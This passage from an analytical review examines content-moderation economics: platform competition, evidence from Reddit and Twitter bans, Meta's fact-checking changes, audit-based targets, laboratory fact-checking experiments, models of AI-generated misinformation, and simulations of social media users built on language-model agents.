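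The popular platform can therefore be strict when few readers would follow the outlet. That is more likely when the platform has better features, when users have many friends there, and when tight-knit communities separate the outlet from its more distant readers. Stories that spread widely also help, because those distant readers then make up more of the audience the outlet would lose by moving. If people can comfortably use both platforms, the popular one loses no users by being strict. Sasaki and Langbort deliberately leave out advertisers, because in their model advertisers who want moderation would only make strictness easier.

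### Where banned communities went

Bans on Reddit give a rough idea of how many people follow a community to a laxer site. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 25 moderation actions between 2015 and 2023, from three months before each action to three months after. After two of the bans, members rebuilt their community on Voat, a similar site with looser rules, and many kept their usernames.

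| Banned community | Users traced to Voat | Their comments in the Reddit community before the ban | Their comments in the Voat community after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r/fatpeoplehate (2015)** | 991 | 111,751 | 39,427 | −65% |
| **r/greatawakening (2018)** | 533 | 56,780 | 16,344 | −71% |

Even the people who moved wrote much less. Most members of r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, don't seem to have moved at all. The researchers traced 12 per cent of its 4,550 regular commenters to Voat, although others may have joined under new names. After the ban, its members wrote about 10 per cent fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit. Members of r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum, wrote 28 per cent fewer after it was banned, while the number barely changed for members of the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse after its ban.

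There is no control group to compare these figures with. The sample also included only people who had written at least ten comments in the preceding three months, some of whom would have become less active anyway. Still, falls of two-thirds are large, and they fit the idea that most users won't give up a popular site for an outlet or a community they like.

Organised moves may be harder to stop. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studies r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose leaders backed a move to independent websites. After Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017, former members quickly arranged the move on Discord. In Sasaki and Langbort's model, users respond only to what their friends have already done. But if a group can agree to leave together, its members keep one another's company, and the popular platform has much less power to keep them.

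### Bans after 6 January 2021

After the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and, according to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), removed 70,000 QAnon accounts. Parler, a lightly moderated rival, went offline at about the same time, when technology companies stopped serving it. *Temporal Analysis of Misinformation on Parler* (2023) cites an estimate that misinformation about election fraud fell by 73 per cent shortly afterwards.

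That number doesn't isolate the effect of Twitter's bans. Parler was offline, so banned users had lost an obvious place to go, and the episode provides little evidence about what happens when a strict platform has a lax competitor. Congress had also just confirmed the election result, which may have left people with less to argue about.

Bans on individual influencers avoid some of these problems. *How can we combat online misinformation?* describes a study of 49 million tweets from the six months before and after Twitter banned Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. Discussion of the three men fell, and so did the popularity of many of their ideas. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that overall online attention to banned influencers also falls, which suggests that the discussion doesn't simply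 move elsewhere. However, the 2022 review cites evidence that bans sometimes harden followers' views.

### Policy changes at X and Meta

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, the new management cut moderation staff and relaxed the rules. Twitter had not been especially strict about misinformation before then. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) cites a study of Facebook and Twitter in which the platforms had removed only 8 to 15 per cent of posts linking to Russian propaganda or untrustworthy sources.

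One study, mentioned earlier, found that hate speech nearly doubled after the takeover. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026) lists other studies on fake accounts, participation by academics and environmentalists, and migration to Mastodon. These studies describe how the platform changed, but researchers can't tell from them how much of the change came from laxer moderation, because the new owner also reinstated banned accounts and expanded Community Notes within a few months.

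Twitter's sale complicates even simple measurements of its moderation. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) took tweets from September 2022 and checked in February 2023 which ones Twitter had acted on. The researchers argue that most of the enforcement happened before the sale, so the results mainly describe moderation under the previous ownership.

Narrower changes are easier to interpret. X later stopped showing who had liked a post, which did not increase engagement with reputationally risky content (*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, 2026). This suggests that few people had avoided liking such posts for fear of being seen, though sharing is more public and may be different.

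Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would stop working with professional fact-checkers in the United States. According to the log of company announcements in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), the same announcement covered worldwide changes to the content rules and the feed algorithm. Meta changed the feed again on 27 March and began testing Community Notes in the United States on 7 April. A simple comparison of Facebook before and after January 2025 would combine the effects of all these changes.

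A difference-in-differences study could use countries where Meta kept its fact-checkers as the control group, but those countries may have lost some fact-checking too. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how notes in different languages depend on professional fact-checkers, cites a survey of fact-checking organisations about Meta's decision. In it, 30 per cent expected to publish less, 29 per cent expected to cut jobs, and 8 per cent thought they might close. X would be an imperfect control group for the same reason, since its volunteers often cite professional fact-checks.

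Indicator found notes on very few of the Instagram posts that repeated debunked claims, which is probably the most direct measurement so far of Meta's replacement for fact-checking. There seems to be no public estimate of how much more misinformation Americans now see on Facebook. The AFP study of fact-checks on Facebook gives only indirect evidence, because it compared checked and unchecked stories while the programme was running, and ending the programme could also change what people are willing to post.

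All of these studies also have the problem that platforms choose when to change their rules. In Madio and Quinn's model, a platform relaxes moderation when users want more unsafe content or when moderating becomes more expensive. Suppose growing demand for partisan stories would have raised false stories' share of views from 5 to 7 per cent under the old rule. The platform responds to that demand by relaxing the rule, and the share rises to 8 per cent. A before-and-after study would attribute the whole 3-point increase to the new rule, although the rule caused only 1 point of it.

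Musk's takeover may be less affected by this problem if his own opinions drove the changes more than market conditions did. But it would then be a poor test of models in which platforms maximise profit. It would mainly be useful for showing how users and advertisers respond to a laxer rule, whatever the reason for it.

### Targets and audits

A regulator could set a limit on misinformation and let the platform choose how to meet it. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius study such a limit in the model behind the sharing game. The platform must keep misinformation below a set fraction of all shared content. It can do this by not recommending false articles, but it loses the engagement they would have brought. An audit detects a violation with some probability, and the platform then pays a fine.

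Under their Proposition 4, tightening the target helps only up to a point. Beyond that point, the platform does better by ignoring the target and risking the fine. For example, suppose 40 of every 100 shares are misinformation and the platform earns 1 from each share. If the fine is 100 and audits catch 30 per cent of violations, the expected fine is 30.

| Maximum share of misinformation | Shares lost by complying | Platform's choice | Misinformation shares that remain |
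|---|---|---|---|
| **No target** | – | – | 40 |
| **25%** | 20 | comply | 20 |
| **20%** | 25 | comply | 15 |
| **10%** | 33 | ignore | 40 |

The best target here is about 14 per cent, at which the platform loses 30 shares by complying. A regulator who insisted on 10 per cent would get no reduction. If audits caught more than 40 per cent of violations, the platform would comply with any target, because it could never lose more than 40 shares by doing so. A larger fine would have the same effect. Much of the problem arises because the fine is the same for small and large violations. If the fine grew with the amount of excess misinformation, a platform unwilling to meet the target would still have a reason to get closer to it.

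Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The auditor in the model samples posts and counts the false ones, but the Act sets no numerical limit on misinformation, and its auditors examine whether a platform has met its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to elections and public health. A platform with good procedures could pass the European audit and still show users a lot of misinformation.

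The Act also requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public Transparency Database. Cerulli and colleagues point out that the database describes each decision but leaves out the content, so outsiders can't check whether the decision was right. It also covers only content the platform acted on, not the false posts it missed. To enforce a numerical target, a regulator would need independent checkers to judge a random sample of what users see. As with Facebook's prevalence measure, the regulator would also need the total number of views.

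### Paying platforms to filter

Governments could also pay for moderation. In *Social Media and Misleading Information in a Democracy*, Dave, Chremos and Malikopoulos (2020) propose a scheme in which both the government and competing platforms contribute. They assume that when a platform filters misinformation, it loses engagement and some of its users move to its competitors. The competitors therefore profit from the filtering and can afford to pay for part of it.

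Suppose filtering would cost one platform 10 in lost revenue, while two competitors would each gain 3 and the government values the result at 6. The others' total benefit of 12 exceeds the platform's loss, but the platform won't filter without compensation. If the government pays it 5 and each competitor pays 2.75, the platform receives 10.50 and all four are better off.

Only the platforms know these numbers, and each has a reason to lie about them. In the scheme, every platform proposes levels of filtering for itself and its competitors, and prices for the competitors' filtering. An independent planner averages the proposals. No platform can influence the price it receives for its own filtering, and a platform incurs a penalty if its proposals differ from everyone else's. Dave and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, that payments and subsidies balance, and that the outcome maximises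 the total benefit to the platforms and the government.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Each platform must be able to observe how much its competitors' filtering increases their users' trust in shared facts about democracy, so that it can report any competitor that falls short. The government must also prevent platforms that stay out of the scheme from profiting when others filter. Dave and colleagues suggest publicising which platforms refused to join, so that users will think less of them and not move there. That seems unlikely to deter people who are leaving because they object to filtering, and they may well use the list to choose where to go. If so, a platform could refuse to pay and still gain users from the ones that filter.

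## Laboratory experiments with paid participants

Laboratory experiments avoid the problems that make rule changes on real platforms hard to interpret. Experimenters set the payoffs, know whether each message is true, and assign the rules at random. They can also put everyone in a session under the same rule, so senders and users respond to each other as well as to the rule. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, has published two experiments of this kind.

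### Paying for accuracy

Samad and Rentschler (2023), in *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media*, had students play media firms and news consumers. The firm chooses an accuracy *q* between 50 and 100 per cent and pays 10(2*q* − 1)² dollars for it, so 70 per cent accuracy costs $1.60 and 100 per cent costs $10. A computer then sends the consumer a message about the colour of a ball, which is true with probability *q*. The consumer sees the message and its accuracy, and can "affirm" it, which stands for sharing a story. The consumer wins $10 for affirming a true message and loses $10 for affirming a false one. The firm earns $10 from any affirmed message, true or false.

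The experiment had four versions. In the competition version, the consumer saw messages from two senders and could affirm only one. In the fact-checking version, the computer checked a quarter of messages at random and deleted the false ones, and the sender then had to choose and pay for a new accuracy. The fourth version combined competition and fact-checking. The 201 students each played 20 rounds of one version, switching roles and partners at random, and one randomly chosen round determined their pay. They earned $21 on average, including $7 for turning up.

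With a single sender, the equilibrium accuracy is the lowest one the consumer will accept. A risk-neutral consumer would accept anything above 50 per cent, but most people are risk-averse. With the degree of risk aversion in Samad and Rentschler's worked example, the minimum is 71 per cent.

Fact-checking lowers this minimum. If the sender chooses 64 per cent, then 36 of every 100 messages are false and the computer deletes 9 of them. Of the 91 that survive, 64 are true, or about 70 per cent, which is roughly what the consumer originally wanted. The sender saves money because the consumer trusts surviving messages more. Fact-checking crowds out the sender's spending on accuracy, much as inspection crowds out effort in Ng and Taylor's game, and the consumer is no better informed.

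Two competing senders are like bidders in an auction where the losers also have to pay. Each wants to be slightly more accurate than the other, so no fixed choice is stable and both choose their accuracy at random. In equilibrium, both expect zero profit. Each chooses 50 per cent accuracy, which amounts to giving up, about 17 per cent of the time, and otherwise chooses between 71 and 100 per cent. For any *q* in that range, the chance that a sender's accuracy is *q* or less is (2*q* − 1)².

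| Version | Students | Predicted average accuracy | Observed average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 52 | 71% | 73.9% |
| **Fact-checking** | 50 | 64% | 75.5% |
| **Competition** | 51 | 81% | 80.9% |
| **Competition and fact-checking** | 48 | 82% | 78.9% |

The last two rows show corrected predictions. The working paper gives 72 per cent for competition because it leaves out the senders who give up. It also predicts that adding fact-checks to competition will reduce accuracy, but its own formula implies a slight rise, because some of those senders return when the minimum is lower.

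Competition raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and average accuracy was very close to the equilibrium level. Consumers in this version almost always saw at least one message that was at least 75 per cent accurate. In equilibrium, this would happen 94 per cent of the time. Samad and Rentschler also conclude that fact-checking reduced accuracy when senders were competing, but the 2-point difference is not statistically significant.

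### Why fact-checking did not raise accuracy

The theory had predicted that fact-checking would fail to raise accuracy. A sender with 74 per cent accuracy has a 6.5 per cent chance of losing a message to the checker, and replacing it costs about $2.30, so the expected penalty is 15 cents. One more percentage point of accuracy would cost 20 cents and save less than a cent in expected replacement costs.

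Surprisingly, accuracy didn't fall. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of fact-checking runs from about −1 to +4 points, which rules out the predicted drop of 6. This is probably because consumers hardly changed their standards. They should have accepted less accurate messages once they knew about the checks, but at 70 per cent accuracy they affirmed significantly fewer messages than in the baseline. A sender facing consumers like these has no reason to cut accuracy. In the baseline, consumers affirmed 44 per cent of messages at 60 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent at 70 per cent accuracy, so the average profit was about $4.00 at the lower level and $7.40 at the higher one.

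Fact-checking did protect consumers. Of the messages they affirmed, 25 per cent (106 of 428) were false in the baseline, compared with 18 to 19 per cent with either competition or fact-checking alone. In equilibrium, fact-checking would not have changed this percentage, because senders and consumers would have adjusted to the computer's deletions. The deletions had their full effect in the experiment only because participants did not adjust as predicted. Samad and Rentschler conclude that competition is highly effective and fact-checking is not. This is true of senders' spending, but not of the messages consumers affirmed.

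The result for competition depends on what senders want. These senders earned the same whichever colour the consumer believed in, whereas the rival news sources in the earlier simulation wanted political influence and did best by using some of their outlets to mislead. Even with honest readers, theory doesn't always favour competition. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that a sufficiently sceptical reader can be better off with a single source. In *Reducing misinformation on social media* (2026), the journal version of their experiment, Rentschler and Samad remark that models of misinformation have rarely been tested rigorously. Their examples include the sharing game and the model of rival news sources, neither of which their own experiment tests.

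### Checking posts before a vote

The second experiment is closer to a social network. In *Moderating (Mis)information*, Meyer, Mukherjee and Rentschler put 180 students at Georgia State University into groups of five, which voted in each round on whether a hidden jar was brown or purple. Each member earned 50 francs (about 34 cents) if the majority was right. Each also had a private number *p* between 0 and 100, and earned *p* francs if the group chose brown and 100 − *p* if it chose purple. About half the members had numbers so extreme that they would have voted for their favourite colour even if they knew it was wrong, which gave them a reason to mislead the others.

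Before voting, members could buy a clue about the jar. One unit of information made the clue 55 per cent accurate, and each further unit added 5 points at a rising price. They then decided whom to follow, and could post the colour of their clue and the number of units they had bought. Both could be lies. The researchers compared three ways of checking posts:

- **Individual checks:** any member could pay 5 francs to check a post.
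- **Platform checks:** the computer checked each post with a 20 per cent chance, at no cost to the group.
- **Both** together.

Everyone who could see a post also saw the result of any check on it. The comparison group came from earlier sessions without moderation. *Social Media, Misinformation, and Voting Decisions* (Mukherjee and Rentschler, 2021) describes these sessions. In those sessions, groups chose the right colour 62 per cent of the time when they couldn't communicate, 71 per cent when posts had to be truthful, and 58 per cent when members could lie.

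Without moderation, 41 per cent of posts were false, according to Meyer and colleagues (47 per cent in the 2021 paper). All the policies reduced this share. Individual checks reduced it slightly more than platform checks, and the two combined reduced it most, by 22 points to about 19 per cent.

Groups made significantly better decisions with individual checks, alone or combined with the platform's, than without moderation. They also earned more, even after paying for the checks. Their decisions were statistically as good as when nobody could lie. Platform checks alone were free but didn't significantly improve decisions.

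Members and the computer checked similar shares of posts, so the amount of checking doesn't explain the difference. The explanation may be that members could choose which posts to check. Suppose a member sees four posts and only one could change their vote. Random checking will cover that post one time in five, but a member who pays for a single check can pick it every time. The experiment didn't isolate this explanation. Isolating it would require making members pay for checks on randomly chosen posts.

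In half the sessions, anyone caught posting something false also had their posts checked automatically for the next two rounds. This extra scrutiny did not deter false posting. Under individual checks, the false share rose, and the researchers don't know why. In the inspection game, a harsher penalty fails to deter because reviewers check less, and members here may have left known offenders to the computer. But that can't explain why scrutiny had no effect under platform checks, where the computer's checking rate never fell below 20 per cent. *Moderating (mis)information*, the version published in *Public Choice*, adds that scrutiny led fewer members to post.

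All the policies made members follow more people than they did without moderation. This gives a platform some reason to moderate to increase engagement, provided its users can tell that the feed has improved.

In this experiment, "misinformation" includes posts that report the colour of a clue honestly but exaggerate how much the member paid for it. Such posts accounted for about 43 per cent of misinformation in the unmoderated sessions, measured by the units people claimed to have bought. A check marked these posts as inaccurate without showing which part was wrong, so it could discredit a useful clue.

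Mukherjee and Rentschler could solve the game only for groups that don't communicate, and they call the version with a platform intractable, so their experiment doesn't test an equilibrium. Readers can rank the policies from the results, but nobody knows how rational players would have behaved under them.

### More honesty than the theory predicts

*Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, a conference poster by Samad and Rentschler, reports a third experiment, which tests whether people lie more when a checker will catch some of their lies. The receiver guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, and the receiver earns $2 for a correct guess. The sender commits to a rule for what to say about each colour, and the receiver sees the rule. A computer flags false messages with a probability of 0, 25, 50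 or 75 per cent, depending on the group.

Without flags, the sender's best rule is to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. Half of the "red" messages are then true, which is just enough to persuade the receiver, as in the earlier example of partial labelling. If the computer flags a quarter of lies, the sender can lie about two-thirds of blue balls and still keep half of the unflagged "red" messages true. If it flags half of lies, the sender can do the same by lying about every blue ball. Flagging helps the receiver only when the computer flags more than 50 per cent of lies.

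The 240 students did not behave as the theory predicts. Senders lied no more often when flags were more likely, and receivers adjusted their guesses to the probabilities roughly as Bayes's rule implies. Flagging therefore helped even at rates where the theory predicts it should be useless. The poster gives no effect sizes, but the result agrees with the media-firm experiment, in which senders also failed to take advantage of the checker. Receivers, though, seem to have made better use of the checks than consumers did in that experiment. Perhaps it is easier to take a visible flag into account than to allow for messages that have disappeared.

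Samad and Rentschler's main explanation is that people dislike lying. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, offer another. In their experiments, senders recorded true and false video messages about news events, and mistakenly believed that the true ones were more persuasive. The difference matters for moderation because people who dislike lying will probably stay fairly honest, while those who underestimate how well lies work may become less honest once they see figures on how their messages perform, as anyone who runs a social media account does every day.

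Evidence of excessive trust is weaker. If everyone who bought a clue in the unmoderated voting groups where members could lie had ignored the posts and voted with their clue, those groups would have been right 69 per cent of the time instead of 58. Part of this gap comes from partisans who disregarded their own clues, since groups that couldn't communicate also did 4 points worse than if every buyer had voted with their clue. The remaining 7 points suggest that false posts misled some voters, though the gap could also be larger because more partisans had bought clues.

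Some consumers in the media-firm experiment made the opposite error when they had two competing sources. At 85 per cent accuracy, affirming a message was worth $7 on average. Everyone affirmed such messages in the baseline, but 8 per cent of consumers refused to under competition, even though the odds were the same.

### From the laboratory to a platform

The most important difference is that consumers in the media-firm experiment could see exactly how accurate each sender was. If they couldn't, a sender would gain nothing in a single round by spending on accuracy, with or without a competitor. Real readers have to judge an outlet by its reputation, which takes time to build. The experiment excluded reputation by changing partners every round. The benefit of competition should therefore apply most to outlets whose record readers know, and least to anonymous accounts.

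Individual checking may also work less well in a large group. If the other four members of a group vote at random, one member's vote decides the result 37.5 per cent of the time. Correcting a mistaken vote is then worth about 19 francs to a member with no favourite colour, well above the 5-franc cost of a check. In a group of 1,001, the same correction is worth about 1.3 francs. A public check also corrects other people's votes, but each member would rather someone else paid for it. *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, another experiment, found that people checked less when their attention was limited or when they had already heard a claim, and that money did not solve the problem.

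These games use coloured balls and jars, so they leave out politics. The private payoffs in the voting experiment give people a reason to mislead, but the task doesn't involve their political identities. In the earlier experiments on sharing, partisan motives influenced which stories people passed on. The laboratory games also didn't let followers reward or punish whoever shared a message. Asako, Kamijo and colleagues (2026) have designed a game and an experiment, described in *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback*, to examine whether likes and negative comments can reduce the sharing of fake news. Such an effect would be close to the discipline effect in the sharing game.

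Participants also knew from the instructions that the computer would check 20 or 25 per cent of messages, and it did. This amounts to full commitment by the platform, so the results are a better guide to a published, audited checking rate than to the partly hidden enforcement most platforms use.

The senders' honesty is the finding least likely to carry over outside the laboratory. The experimenters assigned the role at random, so the results describe an average student. People who run misinformation sites chose to do so, and those who dislike lying presumably chose something else. Site operators have also had years to learn what works, while the students had 20 rounds. Ordinary users may well resemble the students, and if so, partial fact-checking would help more with them than the equilibrium implies. For professional outlets, the equilibrium prediction that senders will offset the checks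 could still be the better guide.

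## AI-generated misinformation and simulated populations

The senders in most of these models and experiments are people or news outlets. Software can now write plausible falsehoods at almost no cost, and two recent models describe how this affects the supply of information. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models AI companies, their users and government regulators. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy strategies that have done better instead of having to work out a best response, so the model also shows how a group reaches an equilibrium.

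### Strategies that spread when they pay

Each company generates either true or false information, each user adopts or ignores it, and each regulator is either active or inactive. Let *x* be the share of companies that generate true information, *y* the share of users who adopt AI content, and *z* the share of regulators who are active. A company's average payoffs are:

- **True information:** *yR* + *zF* − *C*
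- **False information:** −*yL* − *z*α*F*

Here *R* is the revenue from users who adopt true information, *C* is the cost of producing it, and *L* is the damage to the company's reputation when users adopt false information. Active regulators pay honest companies a reward *F* and fine dishonest ones α*F*.

Under replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads if it pays more than the group's average, and it spreads faster the bigger the difference. For companies, this gives

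rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*y*(*R* + *L*) + *z*(1 + α)*F* − *C*].

The bracketed term is the advantage of honesty over lying. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow when nearly all companies already behave alike. Suppose *C* is 10, *R* and *L* are both 3, *F* is 2 and α is 2, so the fine is 4. If every regulator is active but only half of users adopt AI content, the bracketed term is 3 + 6 − 10 = −1, and lying spreads. If all users adopt it, the term is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, and honesty spreads.

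A state is evolutionarily stable if the groups return to it after a few players switch strategies. Seven states can be stable, each only when all three conditions in its row hold.

| Information, users, regulators | Companies | Users | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False, ignore, inactive** | any *C* above 0 | adopting falsehoods doesn't pay | regulating doesn't pay |
| **False, ignore, active** | (1 + α)*F* < *C* | adopting falsehoods doesn't pay | regulating pays |
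| **False, adopt, inactive** | *R* + *L* < *C* | adopting pays even if content is false | regulating doesn't pay |
| **False, adopt, active** | *R* + *L* + (1 + α)*F* < *C* | adopting pays even if content is false | regulating pays |
| **True, ignore, active** | (1 + α)*F* > *C* | adopting doesn't pay even if content is true | regulating pays |
| **True, adopt, inactive** | *R* + *L* > *C* | adopting true content pays | regulating doesn't pay |
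| **True, adopt, active** | *R* + *L* + (1 + α)*F* > *C* | adopting true content pays | regulating pays |

Users may adopt content they know to be false because in the model they also incur a penalty for missing out on AI. Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives can curb misinformation alone, but the fifth and sixth rows show that either can if it is strong enough.

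Two states can also be stable at once, which happens whenever α is between 1 and 4, given the costs above and the paper's values for users and regulators. At α = 2, with all regulators active, more companies become honest if more than two-thirds of users adopt AI content, and more users adopt it if more than half of companies are honest. The population ends up with true information if it starts above both levels and false information if it starts below both. A regulator could therefore raise the fine until both groups had switched, then lower it again without either group switching back. The published simulations don't show this possibility because they compare α = 1 with α = 10, and the starting point makes no difference at either value.

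Harsher fines reduce lying in this model, unlike in the inspection game at the start, mainly because regulators' gain from regulating doesn't depend on how many companies lie. That gain even rises when users adopt true information, so regulators never relax once companies become honest. The companies also earn nothing from falsehoods that users adopt. If they earned 3, as they do from true information, the fine and reward together would have to exceed 7, instead of 4, to keep honest companies from lying.

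### When AI makes content cheaper

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models a platform, producers and consumers, who act in that order. The platform chooses how much low-quality content to remove (*m*, from 0 to 1) and how strongly to amplify each kind of content (γ). Producers decide how much high- and low-quality content to make. Consumers see an imperfect signal of quality and can spend resources to verify it. Verification makes the signal more reliable for everyone, but consumers consider only their own benefit, so they verify too little.

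The platform's profit is

θρ[γ_H *Q*_H + γ_L(1 − *m*)*Q*_L] − cost of moderation,

where *Q* is the quantity of each kind, ρ is the advertising revenue per amplified unit and θ is the platform's share of it. Producers keep the rest and pay for AI and skilled labour. The main assumption is that AI can easily replace labour in low-quality work, while in high-quality work the two are complements.

At the paper's baseline values, a producer with a productivity of 1 spends 2.80 on a unit of low-quality content and 7.82 on a unit of high-quality content. Halving the price of AI reduces these costs to 1.51 and 6.56, or by 46 and 16 per cent. Zhang and Zhang conclude that cheaper AI increases low-quality output, gives it a larger share of attention and lowers social welfare.

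The percentages make the change in incentives look larger than it is, though. In absolute terms, this producer saves 1.30 per unit on low-quality content and 1.27 on high-quality content, so the difference in profit between the two hardly changes. Whether pollution grows then depends on how productive different producers are and on what the platform amplifies. If the platform followed the profit formula above, it would never moderate, because moderation costs money, reduces advertising revenue and leaves producers' payoffs unchanged.

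Zhang and Zhang say that they calibrated the parameters rather than estimating them from data. The baseline values give AI a weight of 0.65 in low-quality production and 0.35 in high-quality production. If these weights were swapped, halving the price of AI would cut the two costs by 33 and 28 per cent, so most of the baseline difference in cost reductions comes from the weights and not from how easily AI replaces labour. The abstract claims that the equilibrium is unique, but the paper proves only that one exists.

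### What a model's own simulation can check

Both papers present simulations as validation. Li and colleagues solved their equations numerically, some of them from 64 starting points, and found the outcomes that the theory predicts. This is a useful check on the algebra. For example, the paper's printed stability condition for the outcome where companies produce false information and users ignore it includes the bonus regulators get when users adopt true information. That bonus can't matter when no company produces true information, and changing it in the simulation had no effect, so the table above leaves it out. But the numerical solution would match the equations whether or not real companies behaved as the equations describe.

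Zhang and Zhang also simulated 100 varied producers, 300 consumers and a platform that learns by trial and error. When they raised the price of AI from 0.6 to 1.4, the share of attention going to low-quality content fell from 95 to 57 per cent. The simulated platform's objective also includes users' trust, which adds an incentive to moderate that is missing from the profit formula. The result therefore holds in a somewhat different model, but the costs and behaviour are still assumptions.

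Some of the paper's checks were almost bound to succeed. It proposes an index of information pollution and reports a correlation of −0.84 between the index and social welfare in the simulation. One of the index's four components is the loss of social welfare, so the correlation partly compares welfare with itself. Calling the simulated policy a "tax" on low-quality content is also misleading, because it raises the platform's share of advertising revenue from all content, regardless of quality.

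### Agents with rules fitted to data

A simulation can bring in outside evidence if researchers fit its rules to real behaviour. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) used about 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about Covid-19 vaccines from 74,234 users. They fitted the simulated users' activity and the reliability of their sources to this data, then let the simulated users post and reshare for 306 days.

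The researchers compared two ways of estimating what a ban would do. The usual method deletes from a finished record everything the banned users did after a certain date. The other bans the same users partway through the simulation, so other posts replace theirs in people's feeds. With the most effective method of choosing five users to ban, deletion reduced the low-quality share of daily content by 7.5 percentage points, while banning the users during the simulation reduced it by 5.9. About a fifth of the expected benefit disappeared because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts.

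The simulation passed one fairly demanding test. When the researchers removed the top spreaders one by one, the network of low-quality reshares shrank at about the same rate in the real and simulated data, although they had not fitted the model to match this. They did not, however, compare the simulation with an actual ban. Its agents also follow fixed rules, like the saboteurs in the simulated Community Notes ratings. The agents fill the gap left by banned users only because their feeds change, so the model leaves out any fear, anger or learning that a ban might cause in real users.

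### Platforms populated by language models

Language models can simulate social media users without a researcher writing a rule for every situation. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 GPT-4o-mini agents profiles based on respondents to a US election survey. The agents could post about news headlines, repost, and follow one another. Over 10,000 steps they split into partisan clusters, and the top 10 per cent of users collected 75 to 80 per cent of followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers.

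The researchers then tried six reforms, running each five times:

- **Chronological order** for posts from unfollowed accounts spread attention much more evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But partisan users gained influence.
- **Demoting popular posts** also spread attention, though less.
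- **Boosting posts from the other party** had little effect.
- **Promoting empathetic and reasoned posts** weakened the advantage of partisan users and slightly increased ties between the parties, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- **Hiding follower and repost counts** barely changed the network.
- **Hiding profiles** barely changed it either.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, since they appear even without a recommendation algorithm. But the unreformed platform had a simple one, which filled half of each feed with popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The sharp drop in inequality under chronological order suggests that this algorithm mattered. The finding about partisan users also seems to conflict with the audit of Twitter described earlier, in which engagement ranking amplified hostile partisan posts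 more than a chronological feed did. Larooij and Törnberg call their results a starting point and say that validation remains a problem.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared ways of drawing attention to reliable news by showing 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets. News attracted 1.1 per cent of the agents' engagement in an ordinary feed, 7.6 per cent when the researchers inserted two news posts, and 40.8 per cent when they put those posts near the top. This last result may reflect how language models behave more than how people do. In the ordinary feed, 70 per cent of engagement went to the first three posts, and each agent received the whole feed as one long prompt instead of scrolling through it.

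The researchers also compared the inserted posts with a field experiment on YouTube, where the share of viewing that went to news rose by 1.36 percentage points for each extra point of news in the recommendations. In the simulation, the corresponding rise in the share of engagement was 1.33 points with two inserted posts and 1.11 with four. The match is close, but an agent that picked posts at random would produce a rise of 1.00 points.

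### Whether the agents behave like people

In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from published survey experiments. A prediction passed if it was statistically equivalent to the human result within 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, but always predicting "no effect" would have passed on 72, including 42 of those 58. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 could predict people's responses, since random error alone would have produced only one or two such passes.

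Shao and colleagues then ran a preregistered test in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, simulated 4,003 Americans from an earlier experiment, using each person's answers from before the treatment. The treatment told people that 79 per cent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. It had almost no effect on people's intention to speak up, and the model reproduced this result, although a guess of "no effect" would have done so too. But people's beliefs about what others think rose by 0.351 standard deviations, while the model's rose by only 0.065. The researchers chose to emphasise this comparison after seeing the results, but it is a reason for caution in simulating people to study moderation, where outcomes depend heavily on how far people update their beliefs.

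Other simulations exaggerate effects. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) recreated the Facebook voting experiment described at the start. As in the real experiment, messages about friends' voting worked better than plain information, but the simulated effects tended to be too large. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) cites large replication efforts that suggest the same tendency. Because simulations can err in either direction, no single correction factor would fix them all.

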